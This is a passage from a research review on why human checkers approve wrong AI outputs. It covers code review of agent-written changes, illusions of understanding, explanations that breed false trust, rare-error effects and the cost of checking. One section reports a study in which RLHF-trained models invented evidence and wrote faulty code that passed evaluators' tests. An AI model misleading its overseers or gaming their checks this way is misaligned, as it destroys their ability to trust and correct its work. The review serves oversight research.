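Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or because they broke other code, but rejected others only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so not every rejected patch was faulty in the sense used here. METR also notes that a human programmer would normally get feedback and a chance to revise. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

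Reviewers differ in how much they rely on tests. One of Khojah's participants, an engineer with eight years of experience, would glance at AI-written code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise "depend on the test cases". A developer with two years of experience thought AI-written code was especially likely to pass its tests and still be wrong. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said their willingness to review an AI-written change depended partly on evidence beyond the project's automatic checks. These statements describe habits and intentions, so they don't show whether passing tests create false assurance. To learn that, researchers would have to show reviewers the same faulty code with and without a passing test result and ask how sure they were.

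Tests provide even less independent evidence when an agent writes both the tests and the code. If the agent misunderstands the task, both may contain the same mistake. The code then passes, and the reviewer sees a reassuring result even though the code is wrong.

### Pull requests in real projects

Open-source projects keep public records of how people handle AI-written code. A programmer or agent proposes a change in a "pull request", others may comment on it, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, and the people making those decisions have a stake in the result.

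The records show little human review of agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had reviews only from other agents. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. Maintainers can read a change without commenting, so the share that people looked at is higher by an unknown amount.

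People may have more to discuss when they review AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues, in which projects merged pull requests with an AI co-author faster and with fewer recorded comments. Both results could hold if projects approve most AI-written changes with little discussion but discuss a few at length. The two studies also used different samples.

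Agents increasingly act as reviewers. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, a 2026 study of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects, found that projects often reached decisions faster when an agent began the review or when several agents took part, but review quality did not improve. The study was observational, and projects may have used agents more on changes that were easy to decide. Still, the quality result agrees with Tufano's finding that an AI's comments did not help developers find more of the serious problems, although Tufano's developers did not save time.

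The share of AI-written changes that a project merges without alterations does not show how often review fails, because the merged changes may be sound. If a project merges 90 of 100 agent-written changes as they stand, all 90 could be good, or 40 could contain faults that nobody noticed, and the record would look the same. A maintainer may also knowingly approve a change with a small flaw, intending to fix it later or judging that it is not worth a delay.

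A later reviewer's objection to a merged change is weak evidence that the original reviewer missed a fault, because standards change and reviewers disagree about style. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about 15 of the 47 human-written patches that their own projects had merged, although on average they considered the human patches about 90% of the way to being acceptable.

Researchers could get better evidence by tracing faults found after a merge to the changes that introduced them, then checking whether a reviewer could have seen each fault at the time. This would miss undiscovered faults, so it would give a minimum number of wrong approvals, not a rate. It also wouldn't show how confident the reviewers had been. METR asked its maintainers to rate their confidence in each decision from 1 to 10. If projects recorded a similar rating with every merge, researchers could compare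 the ratings for changes that later proved faulty with the ratings for those that didn't.

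## Why can a wrong output feel well understood?

Alexey Grigorev recalled thinking the command that deleted his database made sense. Other people who approve a wrong output may also read it, feel that they understand it and see no reason to look further. Psychologists have studied this feeling of understanding for more than twenty years, mostly by asking people about devices such as zippers and helicopters, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods. The experiments show fairly clearly that people overrate their understanding. Much less research tests whether this leads people to approve wrong outputs or feel sure of them.

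### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, named the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on memory and the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to lead to the next, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

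Rozenblit and Keil found a larger effect for causal mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises the proposed reasons. Someone who can't name the capital of Peru notices at once. A sewing machine has parts within parts, and a person who can name the needle, the bobbin and the pedal may feel that they know how it works without knowing how the stitch forms. It is also hard to say when an explanation of a mechanism is complete, so people can't easily tell how much they are missing. Most people rarely have to explain mechanisms, so they seldom discover the gaps in their understanding.

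People may also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that everyday language encourages this confusion. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves carry sound.

AI-written code seems likely to produce the same illusion, although this is an extrapolation from household devices. Like them, a program is a causal mechanism with parts inside parts. A reviewer who can state the purpose of every function may feel they know what the program will do, and still not know what happens when one function passes an unexpected value to another.

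The illusion is also smaller than it first appears. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had people rate six things, explain one of them and then rate all six again. In two of their three experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Average ratings on the seven-point scale changed as follows:

| Experiment | The thing explained | The five things not explained | All six, when people explained nothing |
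|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (devices) | 3.99 to 3.60 | 3.99 to 3.45 | no such group |
| 2 (devices) | 3.47 to 3.11 | 3.47 to 3.03 | 3.56 to 3.37 |
| 3 (devices, nature, economics) | 4.07 to 3.86 | 4.01 to 3.59 | 4.10 to 3.95 |

The drop for the explained item was never more than 0.4 points. People who explained nothing also lowered their ratings, by about half as much in the second experiment and about 70% as much in the third. Meyers and colleagues note that people often give higher ratings the first time they answer a subjective question than when they answer it again. A study that measures understanding before and after an explanation will therefore exaggerate the illusion if it has no comparison group of people who explain nothing.

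More surprisingly, the middle column shows that after trying to explain a zipper, people also claimed to know less about snow or about trade with China. The usual account of the illusion, that explaining a thing exposes gaps in one's knowledge of it, can't be why people lower their ratings of something else.

In the doctoral thesis *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion*, which reports further experiments, Meyers (2024) proposes that failing to explain how something works has two effects. People notice the gaps in their knowledge of that item, and they temporarily feel less knowledgeable about most other things. For the items people explained, their sense of understanding tended to drop more when there was a larger gap between how well they had thought they understood the item and how good their explanation was. Meyers found no such relationship for the items they did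 not explain.

The distinction would matter to a checker. Noticing a particular gap could make the checker less sure of the flawed output, whereas a general feeling of ignorance would make them less sure of sound outputs too. They might then reject more outputs without getting better at telling flawed ones from sound ones. The thesis also suggests that the illusion is rather fragile. Participants showed it for film plots, contrary to earlier research, but it disappeared when Meyers added everyday procedures to the list of items.

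### Understanding and confidence are different measures

An experiment on the illusion compares two of a person's own ratings, while a calibration study compares a person's confidence with their results. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, distinguish the two measures and report evidence that they can give different results. In three preregistered studies with 607 people in total, they examined whether feeling powerful makes people overrate themselves. In one study, some participants imagined choosing a flatmate for their large apartment, while others imagined urgently needing a room in an unattractive one.

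Körner and colleagues found that power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion of explanatory depth. If the illusion were just overconfidence, power should have affected both to a similar extent. So someone with a large illusion won't necessarily be overconfident about a particular verdict. Körner and colleagues also reviewed the evidence for the popular explanation that abstract thinking causes the illusion, and found that evidence weak.

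Understanding a system is also different from being able to judge its outputs. A lawyer who knows nothing about a language model may immediately recognize an invented court case that an engineer who knows exactly how the model works might miss. Checkers who overrate their understanding of a system could become too sure of an output, but only if they treat that understanding as evidence that the output is correct. Studies of AI explanations have often measured how people feel about the system without testing whether those feelings affect how they judge its outputs.

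### Explanations of single predictions

Chromik and colleagues asked people to imagine they were private lenders on a lending website. A model estimated the risk that each borrower would miss a payment, and a table showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate from an average of 32%. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points. These contributions, known as Shapley values, and the average add up exactly to the model's estimate for that borrower. But because the facts interact, the same fact can have a large effect for one borrower and almost none for another, so a person who has seen a few tables may infer the wrong general rule.

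The researchers ran the study twice, once online and once by video call with a supervisor. Participants repeatedly rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7:

| Stage | Online (107 people) | Supervised (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After describing how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test of predicting its outputs | 4.63 | 4.10 |
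| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On the test, the online group got 2.66 of 8 questions right on average and the supervised group 2.85, while guessing would have given 1.86. The explanations made people feel they understood the model better, but people who had studied them could predict its behaviour only slightly better than chance.

Only the supervised group showed the illusion in its original form, where people's ratings fall when they try to explain the model. The online group's small drop at that stage could easily be due to chance, and their ratings fell clearly only after they saw their scores. Anyone who expected to do well would lower their rating after getting three out of eight questions right, so this later drop looks more like ordinary overconfidence being corrected. Online participants had also spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared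 with almost ten in the supervised group, so explaining may expose gaps only in people who make an effort to explain.

Nobody in either group approved or rejected a loan, or judged whether a prediction was correct. Participants rated their confidence in each test answer, and the online group was more confident despite doing worse. But they were answering questions about what the model would predict, not whether the borrower would pay. The study therefore measured neither wrong approvals nor false assurance. Chromik and colleagues mention research by Kaur and others that comes closer to a checker's work. In that research, data scientists and engineers took visual explanations at face value and failed to use them to uncover problems with the data or the model.

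Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations help people notice a known defect. Their system answered questions about pictures, and in some trials the researchers gave it black-and-white versions, so it couldn't see colour. Its explanations raised people's ratings of its competence regardless of how well it performed, although the researchers had expected them to make the limitation easier to spot. These ratings are closer to trust than to confidence.

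### Explanations from a chatbot

Some researchers expect chatbots to make the illusion worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on how scientists deceive themselves, suggests that people may mistake information they can easily look up or get from an AI for their own knowledge. It predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as outside information becomes easier to get.

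*Overconfidence without Understanding* reports a first test with 102 university students. One group put four questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, whose answers the researchers had controlled in advance. A second group read the same texts without the chatbot, and a third received nothing. All the students then predicted how well they could explain the answers to the four questions, wrote their explanations and rated them.

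The gap between predicted and later ratings was largest in the chatbot group. Those students also wrote less accurate explanations than the students who had read the same texts directly, so the difference must come from how the students got the texts. Perhaps those who asked a chatbot read its answers less closely, or felt that asking a good question was part of knowing the answer.

A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot inflated the students' expectations, because the gap also grows when people rate their finished work lower. The chatbot group wrote worse explanations, so they had some reason to rate them lower. The students also never had to decide whether the chatbot was right, so the experiment is evidence about learning from AI rather than about approving its output.

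### When people must accept or reject the answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to check an AI model's answers. Each participant received eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. Most could follow an argument about such problems but couldn't solve them, so they had to rely on whatever came with the answer.

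The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the model's answer. Another also saw its "reasoning trace", the long text it produces before answering, and a third saw a short summary of that text. A fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the last saw arguments for and against it.

| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
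|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and the reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't support their conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. They draw the same conclusion about one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than 4 points. With about 100 wrong answers per group, that is about four answers, a difference that chance could easily produce.

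They also conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped people to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the trace group and the two-sided group both judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for the group that saw only the answer. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.57 for the trace group, 0.54 for the two-sided group and 0.16 for the answer-only group. The two-sided group did give the fewest wrong approvals, but the difference from the answer-only group is again only about seven answers.

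Part of the confusion comes from the paper's main measure, "false trust", which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, so by this measure every kind of explanation helped, including those the paper describes as harmful.

Explanations can still lead people to approve wrong outputs. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bansal and others, in which explanations made people agree more with an AI whether or not it was right. They also describe a 2025 study by Kim and others that found the same for language models. Those experiments, too, measured what people accepted or relied on, so they are evidence about wrong approvals.

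### Feeling helped by an explanation

The same experiment has a more useful result for the question of false assurance. After each judgement, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them to understand how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues report percentages, from which one can work out the number of answers that the 25 people who saw the full trace accepted:

| Did the trace help them understand? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
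|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| No | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When participants felt they understood how the model reached its answer, they accepted nearly everything, wrong answers almost as often as right ones. When they didn't feel this, they were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the most direct evidence here that a feeling of understanding goes together with wrong approvals.

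The feeling was also poor evidence. It accompanied 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones, so it was only about 1.2 times as likely when the answer was right:

P(right | felt helped) = 62 ÷ (62 + 51) = 55%

A participant who was 50% confident in an answer should therefore have moved to 55% after finding the trace helpful. But participants accepted 98 of those 113 answers, or 87%. Accepting an answer with a 55% chance of being correct was still the better bet in this experiment, where both kinds of mistake counted equally, but it wouldn't be where a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong rejection.

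The table can't show that the feeling caused the approvals. Participants judged the answer before the reasoning, so they may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already decided the answer was right. The table also doesn't show whether participants were confident in their wrong approvals. They rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7, but the reported results cover only what they accepted. Reporting the confidence ratings for those 43 wrong approvals separately from the rest would largely answer that question.

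People also felt helped by explanations that couldn't have shown how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments. V3 was instructed to explain why the given answer was correct, whether or not it was. Participants said these arguments helped them understand how the AI got its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's own traces. A trace isn't a reliable record of a model's computation either, but it does at least come from the model that produced the answer.

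Explanations mattered most to people who couldn't check the answer themselves. Without an explanation, participants who said they immediately knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who couldn't solve the problem. Experts may be less exposed to this risk within their own field, although the radiologists and pathologists who followed wrong suggestions were also experts.

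### Fluent and longer answers

People also judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). They showed people answers from language models, along with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate.

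This comes closer than the studies of understanding to measuring false assurance, because people estimated the chance that a particular answer was right, although they didn't have to approve it. The models' internal confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did, so people had trouble with discrimination as well as calibration.

People can reasonably treat the length of a colleague's explanation as a sign of accuracy. A colleague who gives detailed reasons has usually done some work, since inventing consistent details without knowing the subject is hard and risks embarrassment. A language model can write three fluent paragraphs in support of a wrong answer as easily as in support of a right one, so the length of its explanation is a much weaker sign of accuracy.

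Suppose a colleague is four times as likely to give a detailed explanation with a right answer as with a wrong one, but a model is only 1.2 times as likely. If a checker starts out 70% sure that an answer is right, a detailed explanation justifies about 90% confidence when it comes from the colleague and about 74% when it comes from the model. A checker who habitually trusts the model's explanation as much as a colleague's will be about 16 percentage points too confident, even if they read the explanation correctly.

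In the radiology experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-5, readers accepted more wrong diagnoses when the rationales were better written. This suggests that good writing can affect what people approve as well as what they believe.

### Training on human approval

A model whose training rewards human approval may become persuasive without becoming more accurate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, training rewards those answers too.

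*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that are now old and were small even then. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer to a question about a long text, or each solution to a programming problem, was correct. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF.

The training made evaluators more likely to approve the models' wrong outputs, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs, but it didn't make the models better at either task. The trained models sometimes selected or invented evidence for a wrong answer. In programming, they wrote faulty code that was harder to read and still passed the tests evaluators had devised.

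These figures are rates of wrong approval and don't measure how many evaluators felt sure. The short time limit probably made mistakes more common. The size of the effect is also weak evidence about current models, which differ in both ability and training. The experiment is still important because it identifies a cause outside the checker. The evaluators' job stayed the same, but training had made the output harder to fault without making it right. Palod and colleagues speculate that RLHF also explains why people found the one-sided arguments in their study so satisfying, but they didn't compare models with and without it.

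### Handing over part of the work

Cheatle and Banks also found in their diagnostic experiment that people lose track of how well they are doing when an AI does part of the task. People who handed over only judgement were overconfident, which is the more obvious route to false assurance. But those who handed over memory as well became underconfident, which Cheatle and Banks describe as a known driver of automation bias. Someone who leaves most of the work to a system may come to doubt their own ability, and so defer to the system more.

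If these results carry over to code review, the effect would depend on which part of the work the reviewer leaves to the AI. A reviewer who reads all the code but lets an AI decide whether it is sound still has the facts in front of them and may mistake the AI's judgement for their own, while one who reads only the AI's summary may be more aware of relying on it. The experiment didn't test code, and it measured how well people's confidence matched their accuracy rather than how often they approved wrong advice.

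In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) had 246 people use ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI tended to be more confident and less accurate in judging their own performance.

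An overestimated total doesn't show which wrong answers people felt sure of. Someone who thinks they got 17 of 20 right but got 13 might have been certain about four wrong answers or slightly too sure of all twenty. Fleming and Lau's warning about single ratings at the end of a session applies here. The participants were also solving problems with ChatGPT rather than checking finished work, although anyone who submitted one of its wrong answers had in effect approved it.

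When an AI supplies the explanation, checkers may be less likely to notice gaps in their own understanding. Chromik's supervised participants and the students with the chatbot rated themselves lower after trying to explain things in their own words. A checker can read an AI's explanation and approve the output without doing this.

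## Which conditions make checkers miss errors?

A convincing explanation is one reason people stop looking for flaws. They also miss more flaws when these are rare, other tasks compete for their attention, checking takes effort, or they expect the system to be right. Most research on these conditions counts misses or wrong approvals but doesn't record how sure people felt.

### Rare errors

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that people found about 93% of the targets when half the images contained one, but only about 70% when 1% did. The share they missed rose about fourfold, though the targets were no harder to see. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect.

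Professionals also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in their normal work, where *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts the miss rate at up to 30%. The images were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, but the radiologists may also have been more careful in a session they knew was a test.

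The best summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Across 62 comparisons from 29 publications, people were much more inclined to answer "absent" when targets were rare. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, but people's ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. In most of the experiments, rare targets still appeared in 2% to 5% of images, whereas *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening.

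In a leading explanation, checkers have one threshold for how suspicious something must look before they report it and another for how long they search before giving up. Some movement in the first threshold is reasonable when flaws are rare. Suppose a checker with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8 wants to make as few mistakes as possible and considers wrong approvals and needless rejections equally bad. With the best threshold for that goal, the checker would miss 18% of flaws when half of all outputs are flawed, 77% when 5% are and 95% when 1% are. If a wrong approval is fifty times as bad as a needless rejection, the last figure should be only 30%. The shift towards approval becomes a mistake when people respond to the rarity of flaws without giving enough weight to the harm from a miss.

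A more reliable system can leave people worse at catching the errors that remain. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the checker still considers wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally bad. Per 1,000 outputs, wrong approvals fall from about 38 to about 10, so the overall result is safer even though the checker now catches almost none of the remaining errors. The share of approvals that are sound also rises from 96% to 99%, so a well-calibrated checker will feel surer of every approval, including the wrong ones.

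The remaining errors may also be harder to see, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. But people in these visual search experiments examined images themselves rather than approving an automated system's output, so applying the results to AI is an extrapolation.

Feedback may affect how strongly people shift towards answering "absent" when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that this shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Because targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that "absent" was correct. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and counted more things as targets as real ones became scarcer. A programmer whose approved commands keep running without trouble gets nearly constant confirmation, while a radiologist who learns only years later that a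 woman had cancer gets almost none.

### Competing tasks

In the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias, which researchers had long treated as separate problems, both depend on attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the automated one because it usually runs without help. Advice from a system can similarly reduce attention within a single decision. A pilot who reads an "engine fire" warning already has an answer, and may only glance at the gauges or not look at them at all.

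Competing tasks are among the better-established causes of missed errors. The best evidence is still a pair of experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people caught the automation's failures efficiently when monitoring was their only task. A review found that experts also become complacent when they have other tasks to do.

Competing tasks don't explain every miss. Screening radiologists in the eye-tracking experiments had only one task, and they had looked for some time at most of the cancers they missed. Alberdi objects to the word "over-reliance" and is equally wary of complacency as an explanation, because how a person uses an aid changes from one decision to the next, depending on the case, the person's skill and the aid's design. Removing other tasks should help checkers who aren't looking, but it will do little for those who look at a shadow and judge it harmless.

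### Repetition and time pressure

Checkers who give the same answer repeatedly can start giving it out of habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that part of the low-prevalence effect is sometimes an error in responding rather than in seeing, because people who have answered "absent" many times in a row begin to do so too quickly. Permission prompts encourage the same habit, since the right response is nearly always the same key. That would fit the results from Anthropic's testers, who stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, likewise write that frequent prompts cause fatigue and blind approval. Their evidence is 290 public reports of agents misusing files, which can illustrate the problem but can't measure how much repetition adds to it.

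Repetition probably has this effect only while the system keeps being right. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians judged AI recommendations for 21 short fictional cases. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, and participants learned after each case whether they should have accepted the recommendation. Trust fell slightly over the series of cases shown to half of the participants and stayed level over the series shown to the other half.

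Both series began with four correct recommendations, followed by a wrong one. Of the 68 participants, 28 accepted that fifth recommendation, a lower rate than the study's average for wrong recommendations. Four correct recommendations in a row therefore did not seem to make them less careful, although the error in the fifth case may have been easy to spot.

The evidence that time pressure makes checkers miss more errors is weaker than its reputation suggests. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, consider its effect on automation bias so well established that they did not propose a hypothesis about it. But Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between search tasks with and without time limits, possibly because researchers tend to set tight limits on simpler tasks. In a study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants with 45 seconds per case accepted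 50.5% of the wrong recommendations, and those with unlimited time accepted 49.5%. These figures count unanswered cases as rejections. Without those cases, the timed group accepted 54%, but even that difference might come from the cases, which were not the same for both groups. Pilots in Mosier's 2007 experiment checked less thoroughly when pressed for time, so the effect is plausible, but its size is unclear.

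### The effort of checking

A checker who has found nothing wrong must decide whether to keep looking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this decision with a formula from the theory of search. If an output has a flaw, and finding it takes T minutes on average, then

P(found within t minutes | flawed) = 1 − e^(−t ÷ T)

Each further minute is less likely to reveal the flaw than the one before. Let p be the error rate that the checker believes in, L the harm from a missed flaw and R the work of repairing one, both measured in minutes. The best time to stop is when the expected gain from one more minute has fallen to the minute it costs:

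p × (L − R) ÷ T × e^(−t ÷ T) = 1, which gives t = T × ln[p × (L − R) ÷ T]

If p × (L − R) is less than T, checking isn't worth starting.

In Lijo's example, finding a flaw takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600. Suppose that 10% of outputs are really flawed, and consider four checkers with different beliefs about that rate. Lijo's formulas give the amount of looking and missing, and Bayes' rule gives the last two columns:

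| Believed error rate | Minutes of looking | Flaws missed | How sure the checker is when approving | Approvals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 85% | 99.2% | 91.4% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 42% | 99.1% | 95.5% |
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 | 8% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 20.4 | 2% | 98.3% | 99.8% |

All four checkers feel about equally sure when they approve, because each stops looking once further checking no longer seems worthwhile. The most optimistic checker stops in under a minute and misses ten times as many flaws as the one with the correct belief about the system. The optimistic checker's false assurance comes from a wrong belief about the system, not from laziness or faulty reasoning.

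The mistake also makes a checker look efficient. Compared with the accurate checker, the most optimistic one finishes each output about 12 minutes sooner but loses about 33 minutes overall once the harm from missed flaws is counted. In this example, underestimating the error rate by a factor of five loses 12 minutes per output, while overestimating it by the same factor loses only 4.

In the model, people also miss a larger share of rare errors because it is best to spend less time looking for them. If the true error rate falls from 10% to 2% and the checker knows it, the best time to spend looking drops from 12.3 minutes to 4.3, and the share of flaws missed rises from 8% to 42%. About 8 flawed outputs per 1,000 get through in both cases. The better system saves time without making the results safer, unlike in the earlier calculation, which ignored the time spent looking. Results become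 safer only when the error rate falls below about 0.85%, where it is best not to check at all.

Lijo tested part of the model using language models instead of people as reviewers. A Claude model checked short financial briefs that sometimes contained one wrong figure, and it could look up any of nine lines in the companies' official filings. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. When 30% of briefs contained an error and the reviewer knew that rate, it missed no errors. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of briefs.

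The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so all of the harm came from not looking up those lines. Nearly every review checked either everything or nothing, rather than following the smooth curve in the formula. In another condition, Lijo told the reviewer to treat the 3% figure as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. These results show that the logic works in a system that follows its stated costs, but they are little evidence of what a tired person would do.

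Evidence from people is less exact but supports the same conclusion. In the data-labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took more effort. Lijo also reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI averaged 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of their answers were right. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it averaged 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% of their answers were right. The model predicts this pattern for people who overrate a system, but Lijo points out that consultants with an accurate view of GPT-4 might also have checked little if they thought an experimental task didn't matter much. The times and accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations and don't measure how sure the consultants were.

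Sometimes checkers can't find an error however carefully they read, because the evidence isn't on the screen. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks permission to build a program. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but a malicious component runs a hidden script that reads the user's private login key. To discover this, the user would have to inspect the component, and nothing in the prompt gives them a reason to.

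### Expertise and prior beliefs

Expertise in the subject could help a checker recognise flaws more easily, and knowledge of the system could help them better judge how often to expect flaws.

Two studies of skin lesions suggest that subject knowledge helps checkers reject wrong advice. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* tested 50 general practitioners with a fictitious AI tool. When the tool was right, their share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. When it was wrong, only 10% correctly disagreed with it, though doctors who knew more dermatology were better at rejecting its mistakes. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) gave 223 dermatologists a similar task in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. According to Choudhury and colleagues, these specialists relied more on correct advice than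 on incorrect advice, but mostly kept to their own judgement either way. The studies used different images and procedures, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Both measured whether doctors followed advice, so they provide evidence about wrong approvals rather than false assurance.

Even the most experienced mammogram readers followed many wrong suggestions, and rarity affects professionals in visual search at least as much as novices. Expertise can make a flaw easier to detect without stopping a person from demanding stronger evidence before reporting one when flaws are rare.

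The clinicians in Choudhury's study were mostly nurses judging diagnoses, which nurses don't usually make alone. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones (112 of 680). Yet they trusted the wrong recommendations less, by an average of 0.77 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors. The averages don't show whether the same person doubted a recommendation and then accepted it.

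Participants' acceptance and rejection rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.0 and a threshold (c) of about 0.5, a clear bias towards approval. The scoring did not reward this bias, because slightly more than half of the recommendations were wrong and participants lost as many points for accepting a wrong one as for rejecting a correct one. With the same sensitivity and the best threshold, they would have accepted about 28% of the wrong recommendations instead of 50%. They received feedback after every case, so they could have learned how unreliable the system was. Perhaps they started out believing that medical software is usually right and did not revise that belief enough.

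This was a small pilot study, and participants reported their own credentials to a paid survey panel. Choudhury and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted each recommendation and how self-confident they were in general, such as whether they handled new situations with ease. They did not ask how likely participants thought their own verdicts were to be right, so the study does not show how confident participants were in their 374 wrong approvals. In an exploratory analysis, the gap in trust between correct and wrong recommendations was wider among people with more than ten years of experience and narrower among people who found a case difficult.

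Knowledge of AI seems to have a less straightforward effect. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Sweden and Australia. Respondents identified aircraft in a national security scenario with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most.

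Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. Beginners may have seen AI succeed often enough to expect success without having used it enough to learn where it fails. In the cost-of-checking model, they would underestimate the error rate. This explanation fits the curve, but others could too. The researchers could not assign people to levels of knowledge, and people who know a little about AI may differ from the rest in age, education or enthusiasm. The survey also measured how people used the advice in an imagined situation, where a mistake would harm nobody.

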